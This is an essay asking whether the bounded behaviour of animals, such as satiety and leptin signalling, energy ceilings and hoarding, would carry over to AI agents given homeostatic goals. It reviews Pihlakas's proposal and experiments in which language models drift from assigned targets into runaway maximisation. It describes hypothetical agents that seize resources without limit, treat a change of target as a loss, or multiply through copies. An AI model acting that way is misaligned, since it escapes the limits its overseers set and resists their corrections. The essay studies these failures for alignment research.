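# Why bounded behaviour in living organisms may not carry over to AI agents

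## The argument from bounded organisms to bounded AI agents

Homeostasis is the process by which a living organism keeps an internal variable, such as temperature or stored water, within a range by acting against deviations in either direction. A person shivers and looks for a coat when too cold, then sweats and takes it off when too hot. Hunger follows the same pattern more slowly. A shortage of energy sets off a search for food, which ends after a meal, usually long before the food runs out.

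Some AI researchers see the bounded behaviour of animals as a model for artificial agents. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that would pursue a goal without limit, and animals mostly do not behave that way. They eat, drink and rest until they have had enough, and leave the rest. If they stop because of the structure of their goals, engineers could give an AI agent goals with the same structure and expect it to stop too. But an animal is also limited by the size of its stomach, its metabolism, its single body and its lifespan. It matters a lot which limits make an animal stop, because an AI agent may lack most of them or have limits that no animal has.

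*Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* describes an early homeostatic machine, the "homeostat", which William Ross Ashby introduced in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). The device kept itself stable by adjusting its own parameters when something outside disturbed it.

### Set points, drives and satiety

The set point is the value, or the centre of the range, to which a homeostatic system returns a variable. For human core temperature it is near 37°C, and the body can't stray far from it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) note in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* that a body that has gone beyond 45°C never recovers. The drive, which the animal acts to reduce, is the measured distance of one or more variables from their set points. Clark Hull built a theory of motivation on this in 1943.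 Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) summarise his theory in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* as saying that an animal chooses whatever actions reduce its drive.

A satiety signal is a bodily signal, distinct from a set point, that marks the end of a need and switches the behaviour off. Because food takes time to digest, signals from the mouth and gut generally end a meal before the body has absorbed what it needed.

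Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals eat before they lack anything, in anticipation of a later need. Acting on a predicted deviation before it occurs is called allostasis. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment that shows this. Each day, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop shrank over eight days as the animals learned to warm themselves at the cue. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had warmed themselves to offset a drop that didn't occur.

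### Agents, maximisers and satisficers

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. In each state it selects an action, which takes it to another state and gives it a numerical reward. Over many steps it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the sum of its future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because the agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value.

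A language-model agent is built around a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a passage. Surrounding software gives the model a task. The model writes a next step, such as a web search or a command to run, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Any goals the agent has come from its training and its written instructions, and it does not normally consult a reward formula as it runs.

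"Maximiser" and "satisficer" describe how an agent chooses, whatever it is made of. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A satisficer accepts any action whose result is good enough. Either can have a small or large goal. If the goal is exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, a satisficer makes them, counts once and stops. A maximiser with the same goal counts again because a second count would raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%.

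### Two formulas for a homeostatic goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer simply decides what earns reward, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Keramati and Gutkin instead derived reward from the state of the body. They treat that state as a point in a space with one dimension per variable, and the drive D as the distance from that point to the set point. Reward is the amount by which an action reduces the drive:

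r = D(t) − D(t+1)

The distance can take several forms, and ordinary straight-line distance is the simplest for an example. An animal that is 30 units short of energy and 40 units short of water has a drive of √(30² + 40²) = 50. A meal worth 30 units would reduce the drive to 40, a reward of 10. A drink worth 40 units would reduce it to 30, a reward of 20, so the animal drinks first. After that, the same meal reduces the drive from 30 to 0 and gives a reward of 30. A second meal of the same size takes the animal 30 units past its set point, which raises the drive back to 30 and gives a reward of −30.

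The same plate of food was worth 10, then 30, then −30, depending only on the eater's state. This dependence appeals to people who want an agent that stops seeking more once it has enough.

The agent in this model still maximises the sum of its rewards. Keramati and Gutkin proved that this is equivalent to minimising deviations over time, provided the agent discounts the future. If S is the discounted sum of all the drives that follow the starting state, the discounted rewards over an unending run add up to D(0) − (1 − γ)S, so maximising the rewards minimises S. Without discounting (γ = 1), this guarantee fails, because the rewards along any finite route add up to the starting drive minus the final one. A route through near-starvation then scores the same as a direct route to the set point, if both end in the same place.

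The second formula comes from Roland Pihlakas, who has written about homeostatic goals for AI since 2017. His fullest statement is a post of January 2025, Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025), *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* ("Three Laws" is a co-author's user name). Each objective i has a target and a weight w, and the reward is a weighted sum of squared deviations with a minus sign in front:

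Reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

With a target of 100 paperclips and a weight of 1, an empty bin scores −10,000. The first paperclip raises the score by 199, the hundredth raises it by 1, and the hundred-and-first lowers it by 1. Squaring also makes the agent divide its effort among objectives. Ten objectives that are each off by 1 lower the score by 10 in total, while a single objective off by 10 lowers it by 100, so the agent gains most by working on whichever objective is furthest from its target.

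Keramati and Gutkin base reward on the change in distance, while Pihlakas bases it on the level. The algebra above shows that both rewards lead to the same behaviour in an agent that discounts the future and measures distance the same way in both cases.

### Pihlakas's argument

Pihlakas contrasts his agent with the familiar "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. His case, in steps, runs like this:

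1. An organism pursues several needs at once, such as food, water, rest and company, and each has an optimum. Plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another: double rations are no help against thirst.
2. Going past the optimum does harm, and does it to the very need in question. Overeating is bad for nutrition, quite apart from its side effects on anything else.
3. So organisms turn to whichever need is most pressing, and they stop when every need is near its optimum.
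4. An AI agent with goals of this form would stop too. Having made its 100 paperclips, and with its other objectives in range, it would stay idle and not look for further improvements.
5. It would also be easier to interrupt. Its designers would build it to expect changes of target, and an agent at rest has no strong reason to prevent a new task.

The second step is a stronger claim than it may seem, because a homeostatic agent acts against excess, whereas a satisficer is only indifferent to it. Pihlakas suggests that excess is harmful for "most or even all biological objectives" but offers no survey. Food stored outside the body is an obvious case to check.

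Step 4 depends on whether the variable stays where the agent put it, which the argument leaves implicit. Laurencon and colleagues noticed this in Keramati and Gutkin's original model, where the internal state changed only when the agent acted. The agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever, whereas a real body burns its fuel and has to eat again in a few hours. An AI agent could be more bounded than any animal if its task stays done, as a finished report does. It could also be less bounded if, for example, it has to keep 100 paperclips in the bin while people keep taking them, because that work never ends. Pihlakas calls such goals rate-limited, meaning that they are bounded at any moment but unbounded across time.

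The formula supports step 5 best when the agent has finished. Halting the agent at 60 paperclips leaves a penalty of 1,600, and if the agent judges a proposed new target by its current one, it may see the change as a loss. Pihlakas proposes designing the agent to be open to new targets and giving it objectives such as "be agreeable", though he says the details still need to be worked out and tested.

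Writing down a homeostatic goal also does not ensure that an agent will pursue it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple long-running tasks, including keeping one or several variables at a target. The models understood the objectives and often behaved properly for many steps, but then tended to drift into pushing a single quantity upwards without limit. This finding concerns how well those models followed a goal in their instructions, so it does not refute step 4, which is about agents that really have such goals. But it does mean that putting a target in the instructions is not enough to produce such an agent.

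### What the argument concedes

In an addendum, Pihlakas grants that instrumental objectives, which an agent pursues as means to other ends, can still be unbounded. His examples are accumulating money and building guarantees against future risks. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes an earlier set of test environments that makes the same division, using homeostasis for bounded and biological objectives and diminishing returns for unbounded, instrumental and business ones. With diminishing returns, each further unit is worth less than the last, so the agent has a reason to turn to something else.

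But diminishing returns do not give an agent a point at which to stop. If value grows with the logarithm of money, every tenfold increase adds the same amount of value, so going from 10 to 100 adds as much as going from 1 to 10. The squared formula is almost flat around the target, where a deviation of half a unit lowers the score by only a quarter of a point. Once the agent has met all its homeostatic targets, even a weak pull towards more money is the strongest pull left, so an agent with both kinds of objective does not go idle. Money is arguably worthless to an agent whose targets will stay met, but an agent is rarely certain that they will, and protection against their failing is one of the two things on Pihlakas's own list.

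The squared formula also has a maximum score of zero but no minimum, so an agent would keep giving all its attention to an objective it can never satisfy. Pihlakas acknowledges this problem and compares such an objective to a "negative utility monster" that the agent has to learn to give up on.

Pihlakas considers homeostasis one of several properties a safe agent requires, and never meant it to be sufficient. He made this clear in reply to a reader who objected that a homeostatic agent might build a successor without its restraint. He offers the requirement itself as an intuition. It is most convincing as a claim about people, because human needs have optima, and an AI system that treated "more food" as always better would misunderstand whoever it was feeding. The comparison with animals bears on a separate question, which is whether the agent's *own* goals must also have optima.

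### Three meanings of "bounded"

A bounded objective is a goal that an agent can fully meet, after which more of what it sought adds nothing or does harm. Bounded effort is a limit on the resources an agent spends on its goal, whatever the goal is. Bounded reach is a limit on how much of the world an agent, together with its copies and successors, eventually affects.

An agent can have bounded effort or a bounded objective without having both. A chess program with one minute per move has bounded effort, but its objective sets no upper limit on how well it should play. The agent filling the bin with paperclips has a bounded objective without bounded effort. Suppose it has made its 100 paperclips but assigns a 1% chance to having miscounted and made only 90. Its expected score is −1 (1% of −100). A camera over the bin would cut the chance to 0.1% and the expected loss to 0.1. A guard would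 cut the expected loss to 0.01. Each measure improves the score, and the formula has no term for the resources a measure uses, so a maximiser takes every such measure.

Pihlakas replies to cases of this type that an agent with many objectives would find it wasteful to put a lot of resources into one. That holds as long as the objectives compete for the same scarce resources. An animal's objectives nearly always do, because it cannot graze and drink at the same moment, but an agent with plenty of computing power might attend to all of its objectives at once. His post includes an example of the problem, an AI so intent on proving it has caused no harm that it would use the resources of the whole universe to check, even though "no harm" is a goal with a definite end point.

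Reach is also separate from boundedness, because it depends on how many copies of an agent are running. One agent that fills a bin and stops has done very little, but a million copies will fill a million bins, even though each copy stops when its bin is full.

When a lion sleeps after a kill, all three kinds of bound are present, but an observer sees only that it is not hunting.

| | A lion after a kill | An AI agent with a squared-deviation goal |
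|---|---|---|
| Objective | Hunger ends when the lion has eaten | Same form, by design |
| Effort | Each hunt costs energy and risks injury | No term in the formula; depends on the budget and on how the agent chooses |
| Reach | One body, one territory, a few cubs | Depends on hardware, permissions and copying |

Pihlakas wants AI systems to show "the sane, moderate behaviours of living organisms". He transfers the first row of the table from organisms to AI systems, but some of the benefits he expects belong to the other rows. For instance, he writes that an agent which settles to rest might seriously harm a person but is less likely to affect entire nations. That claim is about reach, and a lion's reach is small at least partly because it is a single animal. He does allow objectives such as "low impact" as extra terms in the sum, which would make effort and reach targets too, but he lists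 measuring impact across individuals, communities and the globe as an unsolved problem.

A sympathetic comment under the post nearly makes the same point. Its writer thinks the design is great for agents with about human intelligence that work at about human speed, with "no spawning of tons of self-clones". Those conditions limit the agents' effort and reach independently of the homeostatic goal.

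### Finding out which limits do the work

Several features of organisms might supply the bounds that the formula leaves out, or might even account for the stopping that Pihlakas credits to the set point:

- Satiety signals end a bout of eating or drinking, and could do so even where more would be harmless.
- Fixed physiology caps what a body can take in and store.
- Metabolic cost makes activity expensive. It also makes it expensive to keep a reserve, meaning resources that an organism holds beyond present need as protection against future shortage.
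- Mortality reduces the value of distant gains. It shortens the effective horizon, the number of future periods that count in a decision once one allows for death, discounting and the limits of foresight.
- Short planning horizons keep most animals from working towards needs they do not yet feel.
- Animals have little access to their own reward systems. They can rarely engage in wireheading, which is satisfying a reward or need signal by acting on the signal itself and not on what it stands for. Nor can they design a successor agent, a modified version of themselves or a separate agent that acts for them.
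- Slow copying restrains the lineage, an individual together with all its descendants or copies.

Healthy wild animals have all of these features together, so observing them cannot show which features limit their behaviour. Researchers need to find organisms that lack one feature but have the others, and see whether they are still bounded. If an animal without a working satiety signal eats far more than others of its species, the signal was doing some of the limiting. If it eats about the same amount, something else was limiting its intake or can take over when the signal is missing. Only then is it useful to ask whether an AI agent has the feature, and the answer may favour the AI agent, which can have a fixed budget or a run that ends on schedule.

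The evidence will rarely isolate the effect of one feature, because an animal that lacks it usually differs in other ways too. If a limit has a backup, removing only that limit will make it look as though it did nothing. Researchers also need to specify which kind of bound has survived in each case, since an animal can overeat enormously without affecting anything beyond its own body.

Keramati and Gutkin ran something close to this test on a simulated animal. It began 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge, and each action moved its internal state up or down by one unit. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. They then varied its starting state, readiness to explore, drive shape and discount factor in turn. Even with no discounting, where their proof of good regulation fails, the animal still avoided extreme states, so discounting did not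 produce the limit in that model. But the model had only one internal variable and those two actions, so the animal could not hoard, work too hard at its task or copy itself. The result therefore concerns a bounded objective and does not test whether effort and reach are also bounded.

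## Satiety signals: how animals stop, and what happens when the signal fails

A few people and many dogs are born with faults in the signals that control appetite, and researchers can produce similar faults in mice. The affected animals still have one stomach, one body and a limited life, so how much they eat is a fairly direct test of what the signal does.

### The feeding loop

Eating is under the control of a fast loop, which ends each meal, and a slow one, which works over days and weeks.

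The fast loop starts in the gut. As food arrives, the stomach wall stretches and the small intestine releases hormones such as cholecystokinin. Nerves and blood carry these signals to the brain, and the urge to eat fades. Hours later, the empty stomach releases ghrelin, a hormone that increases hunger, and the animal looks for food again.

The slow loop starts in body fat. Fat cells secrete the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to the fat they hold, so the amount in the blood is a running measure of the body's energy stores. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* sets out the steps that follow:

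1. Leptin reaches the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and acts on two groups of neurons there.
2. It activates the POMC neurons, which reduce appetite. Their name comes from pro-opiomelanocortin, a large protein that they cut into smaller signalling molecules.
3. It quiets the AgRP neurons, which increase appetite and take their name from agouti-related peptide.
4. When an animal fasts or loses fat, its leptin level falls. The POMC neurons become less active, the AgRP neurons become more active, and the animal eats more.
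5. As the fat returns, leptin rises and appetite falls again.

This is negative feedback, in which the result of an action weakens the cause of the action. According to *Hypothalamic regulation of energy homeostasis*, the finding that levels of the hormone leptin closely follow fat mass helped establish leptin as the feedback signal.

In 2011, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson altered the AgRP neurons in mice so that light would activate them. When the light came on, well-fed mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, without any training. The mice had no shortage of energy, so activity in these hunger neurons was enough to make them eat.

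### Children who make no leptin

Montague and colleagues first identified congenital leptin deficiency in 1997, in two severely obese children of Pakistani origin. Both copies of the children's leptin gene lacked a single DNA base. *Impact of Genetic Variations and Epigenetic Mechanisms on the Risk of Obesity* reports that this shortened the hormone and left very little of it in their blood. Children with the condition gain weight rapidly in their first three months and eat far more than other children. *Hypothalamic obesity* reports that fat comes to make up 55–60% of their body weight. That is well over twice the usual proportion for a child.

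Treatment provides the best evidence that the missing signal causes the overeating, because doctors can replace the hormone and compare the same child before and after. *When Leptin Is Not There*, a review of such cases, reports that two children with this mutation ate less when treated with leptin. One lost 16.4 kg during 12 months of injections. The other lost 10.7 kg of fat over 36 months, although doctors had to adjust the dose, partly because the child's antibodies were neutralising the hormone.

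*Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes two severely obese siblings, a nine-year-old girl and a six-year-old boy, who had measurable leptin in their blood. In laboratory tests, their version of the hormone had no biological activity. Injections of working leptin quickly improved their eating behaviour, and they lost weight. So leptin has to affect the neurons that control eating, not just be present in the blood.

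A slow metabolism does not seem to explain the obesity. Researchers have not found a measurable change in the patients' resting metabolic rate or total energy use, although *Hypothalamic obesity* mentions signs that they may burn fat less well. *Impaired Leptin Signalling in Obesity* cites a comparison by Galgani and colleagues in which patients and control subjects had similar energy use before losing weight. Leptin treatment does increase physical activity, which probably accounts for some of the weight loss. But treated patients also have less desire to eat and feel fuller before and after meals, as one would expect if the treatment restored a satiety signal.

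The deficiency also impairs immunity and sexual development, so these children differ from healthy ones in more than appetite. But neither problem is an obvious cause of extreme hunger, and the quick response to treatment makes such explanations unlikely.

Prader–Willi syndrome is weaker evidence. It results from the loss of several genes on chromosome 15, and many people who have it feel hungry almost constantly from childhood, so their families often have to lock up food. But the syndrome also causes weak muscles, low energy use, hormone deficiencies and learning difficulties, so it can't show what losing a satiety signal does on its own.

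### A faulty POMC gene in Labradors

The loop can also fail further along, at the POMC neurons. Raffan, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *A Deletion in the Canine POMC Gene Is Associated with Weight*, found that some Labradors lack 14 DNA bases in the POMC gene. The deletion disrupts the code for β-MSH and β-endorphin, two signalling molecules made from the POMC protein.

The researchers first compared 15 obese and 18 lean Labradors and found the deletion in ten of the obese dogs and two of the lean ones. They then tested 310 pet Labradors, which weighed 32 kg on average. Each copy of the deletion was associated with an extra 1.9 kg of body weight and a 9.9% higher food-motivation score on a questionnaire completed by owners. In 200 flat-coated retrievers, a closely related breed, the increases were 1.86 kg and 7.4% per copy. These effects are large given that owners decide what the dogs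 are fed.

Later experiments suggest that the deletion increases hunger, so it may not be a fault in satiety alone. Dittmann, Lakatos and colleagues (2024), in *Low resting metabolic rate and increased hunger due to β-MSH and β-endorphin*, tested hunger and fullness separately. To measure hunger, they fed Labradors a standard meal, waited three hours, showed them a sausage and sealed it in a plastic box with holes. Dogs with one copy of the deletion spent more time pawing, biting and watching the box than dogs with none.

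The experimenters measured fullness by fasting 28 Labradors overnight and then offering them canned food every 20 minutes until they left some or vomited. The 12 dogs with one copy of the deletion ate 2.1 kg on average, and the 16 without it ate 1.8 kg. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups took in almost the same energy relative to their body weight. The deletion therefore seems to make dogs hungrier between meals without changing the point at which they stop eating. Dogs with two copies might have eaten more, but the researchers couldn't recruit enough of them for the test.

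The unaffected Labradors, whose satiety signal was intact, also ate far more than they needed. On average, the dogs in this test ate about twice their daily energy requirement in one sitting, and nine of the 16 unaffected dogs vomited or regurgitated at the end.

Dittmann and colleagues also measured energy use at rest, this time in flat-coated retrievers with two copies of the deletion or none. Their fitted equation gives about 161 kilojoules an hour for a 32 kg dog without the deletion and about 120 for one with two copies, roughly 25% less. So an affected dog gains weight both because it tries harder to get food and because it needs less of it. The Labrador evidence still supports a link between the signal and hunger, but metabolism accounts for an unknown part of the extra weight.

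### A homeostatic system can only regulate what it measures

Dittmann and colleagues suggest that the affected dog's metabolism is slower because its body responds as if it were short of energy. Weak signalling from POMC molecules normally accompanies such a shortage, and saving energy would then be the correct response.

The same is true of a child without leptin. However much fat the child carries, the hypothalamus detects as little leptin as it would in starvation, and the rest of the loop responds by making the child hungry.

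An AI agent with a squared-deviation goal could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its target is 100 paperclips in a bin, but the bin's counter is stuck at zero. The agent calculates that one more paperclip will improve its score, makes one, and reads zero again. It repeats this until it runs out of wire, even though its objective is bounded.

A capable agent may have remedies that the child does not. It could notice that wire is disappearing while the count stays at zero, and if its goal refers to the paperclips themselves, it has a reason to check the counter. Its designers could also install several independent counters. Understanding the problem helps a person without leptin much less. *Management of Childhood Obesity* reports that patients with the deficiency have not responded to weight-loss programmes or psychotherapy. These treatments fail because hunger continues whatever the patient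 knows about its cause.

The leptin cases are strong evidence that people need a working signal to stop eating at a healthy level. But even without leptin, a child can eat only so much in a day, so other limits must keep eating finite.

Having the signal doesn't guarantee moderation either. Most people with obesity have plenty of leptin, and *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* explains that their bodies have become resistant to it, so extra leptin is not a general treatment. A satiety signal also applies to only one need. Leptin injections can give a child an ordinary appetite for food, but they don't obviously affect how much money the child will want as an adult. An AI agent would similarly need a working signal for every quantity its designers want it to limit, including resources it acquires only to get something else.

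### Why animals have set points

Natural selection favours animals that stop eating when more food would reduce the number of offspring they can expect to raise. An animal's first reserves of fat may prevent starvation. Further reserves protect against rarer shortages, but each extra gram still takes energy to carry and may slow the animal's escape from a predator.

Some invented numbers show how this produces a set point. Suppose the first unit of fat adds 0.16 to an animal's expected number of offspring, the second adds 0.08, and each further unit adds half as much as the one before. Every unit also reduces that number by 0.03. The third unit is worth having because it adds 0.04, more than the 0.03 it takes away, but the fourth adds only 0.02 and leaves the animal worse off. Over many generations, animals that lose their appetite at three units will leave more descendants than those that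 stop at two or four.

The animal doesn't need to know the costs that made three units the best amount. It inherits an appetite that fades at three units, a set point that reflects the costs its ancestors faced. If those costs later fell to 0.015, a fourth unit would be worth having, but animals would still stop at three until selection changed the appetite they inherit.

The shape of the drive may have a similar origin. Yoshida and colleagues cite Hulme and colleagues, who argue that the properties of Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula match curves relating an animal's state to its probability of survival. On that view, the drive is a rough measure of the animal's risk of dying.

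Selection can also weaken a restraint when its benefits disappear. In ordinary British Labradors, 12% of copies of the POMC gene have the deletion. Among 81 Labradors from an assistance-dog breeding programme, Raffan and colleagues found it in 45% of copies. They suggest that people choose assistance dogs that are easy to train, and that hungrier dogs are easier to train because they respond better to food rewards. They have not shown that this is the cause, but it is plausible that a hungry dog does well when someone else controls its diet.

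Leptin's main function may be to detect starvation, which is a serious objection to treating it as a signal that evolved to make animals stop eating. Falling leptin produces strong hunger, but the high leptin of most people with obesity does not return them to a lower weight. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* mentions another proposal, that leptin's primary role is to let the body store extra fat without damaging other tissues. Both ideas fit an animal that often faced famine and seldom had the chance to become very fat. They also suggest that the body defends itself much more strongly against too little food than against too much.

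Pihlakas's formula has no such asymmetry, so an agent that really followed it would resist excess more firmly than many animals.

But a target of 100 paperclips doesn't reflect any past harm unless the designer has worked it out. If 100 is a poor choice, no history of selection has removed it. The designer does have one advantage over evolution, which is being able to consider the harm that an excess would do to other people. Natural selection shaped animals' appetites through the effects on their own reproduction, regardless of harm to others.

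### Language models asked to stay within a range

A language model has no equivalent of leptin, but it can receive an accurate measurement as text. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested whether such a measurement is enough to keep a model's behaviour within bounds. It gave two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten runs each of 100 steps on every task.

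In the simplest task, the model had to keep one internal variable of a simulated body near 100. At each step it received the current level and replied with the number of potatoes it would eat. The level then changed by that number plus a random amount. The model also received a reward, which fell when the level was more than slightly above or below 100. No reply could lower the level, so when it was too high, the model needed to answer 0 and wait.

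| Task | The model's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one variable near a target | How much to consume | Both models largely succeeded, with rare failures and no runaway consumption |
| Keep two independent variables near their targets | How much to consume for each | Both models often pushed one variable far above its target |
| Harvest two resources with diminishing returns | How to divide up to 10 units per step | Both models often put everything into one resource; a hint to balance them helped but did not prevent every failure |
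| Harvest food that regrows | How much to take | GPT-4o mini took too little, often in a repeating cycle; Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much but did not exhaust the supply |

The failures with two variables could be extreme. In one run, GPT-4o mini was already well above the target for the second variable when, at step 31, it began increasing the amount it consumed by about 5 units at almost every step. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units in a single step, and it finished 10,978 above a target of 100. In another run it behaved properly for about 40 steps, then began to overconsume and finished 227 above the target. It was receiving the correct level throughout.

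The diminishing-returns task produced a similar pattern. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its harvest fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 units into the first resource at every step. It ended with 1,076 units of that resource and 154 of the other.

It is hard to say how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose deliberately reported no overall scores and chose their examples to show how models fail. They did publish their raw logs, and they write that the failures were frequent in the two-variable task and that some runs went well to the end.

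They propose four explanations:

- **Self-imitation.** The model continues the pattern of its own recent replies instead of returning to its instructions.
- **A default to maximising.** When uncertain, the model falls back on the assumption, common in reinforcement learning, that more reward is always available from more of the same thing.
- **Adding up rewards in training.** If training simply adds together the rewards for different aims, ten units of one can be as good as five of each, and the model has no reason to learn balance.
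- **Activation drift.** Long repetition shifts the activity inside the network towards more erratic behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to human stress or boredom, but warn against taking the comparison too literally.

The longest runaway suggests self-imitation. Resources were unlimited, so a model trying to get as much as possible could have asked for a million units straight away. GPT-4o mini instead asked for 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35, which looks much more like continuing a number sequence than maximising. Another version of *BioBlue* also favours this explanation in its abstract, but acknowledges that it does not explain why the runaways happened only with multiple objectives.

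Newer models seem to have a related weakness. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) examines models acting as stock traders with an assigned goal. Recent models generally kept to the goal better than earlier ones when they worked from their own history, but many still drifted when they took over from a model that had already drifted. More explicit instructions helped some of them. The experiment put models under pressure to change goals and did not require them to hold a variable steady, so it supports the view that history matters but does not show that newer models would fail the *BioBlue* tasks.

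A direct test would be to repeat the two-variable task without the message history, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose note the task did not strictly need. If the runaways disappeared, self-imitation would be the likely cause. That result would also suggest a remedy unavailable for animals, since software can clear an agent's record of its past actions before each decision.

The simple format of *BioBlue* makes some explanations easy to rule out. The models didn't have to search for food or estimate hidden quantities, and the text was far shorter than the maximum they could process. Their success with one variable also shows that they could read a level and wait when it was too high.

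The same simplicity makes the result hard to apply to agents in real use. Consumption took no effort or resources, nothing outside the simulation changed, and the models could not write a program to do the arithmetic. The prompts included the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged maximising even though the rewards penalised excess. The two models date from 2024, so the experiment cannot show how current ones would behave.

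Ordinary software around the model could have prevented the worst of these failures by rejecting any request to consume more while the level was above 100. Pihlakas and Kuriakose are more interested in why the models fail this way, and they worry that fixes such as better prompts would only hide an underlying tendency. For someone deploying an agent, however, a software check has an advantage over leptin because it can block an action even when the agent still chooses it, though it works only for quantities the programmer thought to measure.

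## Fixed physiology: limits on what a body can take in and store

The stomach can hold only so much food, and the intestine can absorb only a limited amount of energy each day. These limits are physical, so they hold even in a child who lacks the appetite-suppressing hormone leptin. How much they restrain an animal depends on how high they are and whether the animal can store what it acquires outside its body.

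### The ceiling on energy

Physiologists often express a person's energy use as a multiple of basal metabolic rate, the rate at which the body uses energy at complete rest. Early research on Tour de France cyclists suggested that people can sustain four to five times this rate. In *Extreme events reveal an alimentary limit on sustained maximal human energy expenditure*, Thurber, Dugas and colleagues (2019) found that the limit depends on how long the effort lasts.

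Their new data came from a race across the United States, in which the runners covered about a marathon a day, six days a week, for up to 20 weeks. Six runners used an average of about 6,200 kilocalories a day in the first week. For the three runners whose resting rates the researchers also measured, energy use fell from 3.76 times the resting rate in the first week to 2.81 times in the last. Lower mileage and body weight explained only part of the fall, so their bodies had probably also saved energy in other ways, for example by moving less between runs.

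Thurber and colleagues combined these results with measurements from other long events. They fitted a curve to the highest multiple, M, that people had sustained for d days:

M = 8.78 − 2.73 log₁₀ d

The formula gives a limit of about 8.8 times the basal rate for one day, 6 times for ten days and 3.3 times for a hundred. A later case falls within its three-day limit of about 7.5 times. *Extreme energy expenditure during a 200 km three-day open-water swim* reports that the swimmer used about 14,700 kilocalories a day, more than six times the basal rate.

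The curve flattens at roughly 2.5 times the basal rate, and Thurber and colleagues attribute that level to digestion. They compared endurance events with overfeeding experiments, in which volunteers eat far more than they need and hardly move. They estimated people's energy absorption from their energy use and weight change. It averaged about 2.4 times the basal rate and didn't clearly depend on how long the event or experiment lasted. The overfed volunteers weren't straining their muscles or lungs, so a limit they shared with athletes probably lies in the gut or liver. But the evidence is indirect, and evolution may have given several organs similar capacities.

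Anyone who uses more energy than the gut can supply has to draw on the body's reserves. *Maximal sustainable energy intake during transatlantic ocean rowing* reports that the three runners lost 3.7 kg on average, about 5% of their weight. It found that ocean rowers also couldn't eat enough to cover the energy they used.

A follow-up suggests that the ceiling varies somewhat between people. Best, Sadhir and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-endurance athletes and the metabolic ceiling*, measured 14 athletes during races and training, then used their training records to estimate their energy use over longer periods. The average over 52 weeks was 2.39 times the basal rate, but four athletes exceeded 2.5, and the highest reached 2.74. Thurber and colleagues also mention cyclists and skiers who sustained three to five times the basal rate without losing much weight. One possible reason is that some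 athletes receive glucose through a drip, which bypasses the gut.

Few people come near this ceiling through exercise. SciTechDaily quotes Best as saying that a person would have to run about 11 miles a day for a year to average 2.5 times the basal rate. In ordinary life, people around the world use energy at no more than about twice the basal rate.

People can absorb more energy than they use, which leaves a lot of room for overeating. Suppose someone absorbs 2.4 times the basal rate each day and uses 1.9 times. Thurber and colleagues treat a kilogram of body weight as equal to about five days of basal energy use, so a daily surplus of 0.5 times the basal rate adds 0.1 kg a day, or 3 kg a month. The gain would slow as the heavier body used more energy. The ceiling limits how much people can eat, but it clearly permits severe obesity, as the children without leptin show.

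The ceiling also applies only to energy that passes through the body. The athletes in Best's study used about 4,000 kilocalories a day over a year. A litre of petrol contains roughly twice that daily amount, and a driver can burn ten litres in an afternoon because the fuel goes through the engine instead of the driver's body.

An AI agent's hardware is also limited. A chip can perform only so many operations a second, and an agent confined to one chip can't exceed that number, whatever its goal. Such an agent may be more strictly bounded than a runner, who can draw on body fat for weeks when food doesn't supply enough energy. But an agent with money and the right permissions can rent a second chip, and a person has no similar way to increase how much food their intestine can absorb.

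### Hoarding by rodents

If animals were moderate because their stomachs fill up, those that store food outside their bodies should keep collecting it after they stop eating. Biologists distinguish appetitive behaviour, such as searching and hoarding, which brings an animal into contact with food, from consummatory behaviour, which is the eating itself.

Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013), in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*, explain why appetitive behaviour, such as carrying food home, is a better measure of motivation than eating. The amount an animal eats depends on both how much it wants food and how much it can swallow and digest, but the second limit doesn't apply to the amount it carries home.

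After a period without food, rats and mice usually eat more, but Siberian hamsters eat about as much as before and hoard much more. Golden hamsters respond similarly. In *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster*, Phillips, Robinson and Davey gave them access to food only for limited periods. The hamsters didn't eat more at each meal, but they carried more food away. Those that kept their hoards stayed about as heavy as hamsters with constant access to food, while those that lost their hoards lost weight rapidly.

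Brandt's voles, small rodents from the Asian steppe, can respond to food deprivation by eating more or by hoarding more. In *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation* (2011), Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept voles without food for 48 hours and then fed them. The voles ate more than usual over the next two hours if they had nowhere to store food, but hoarded more instead if they could store it.

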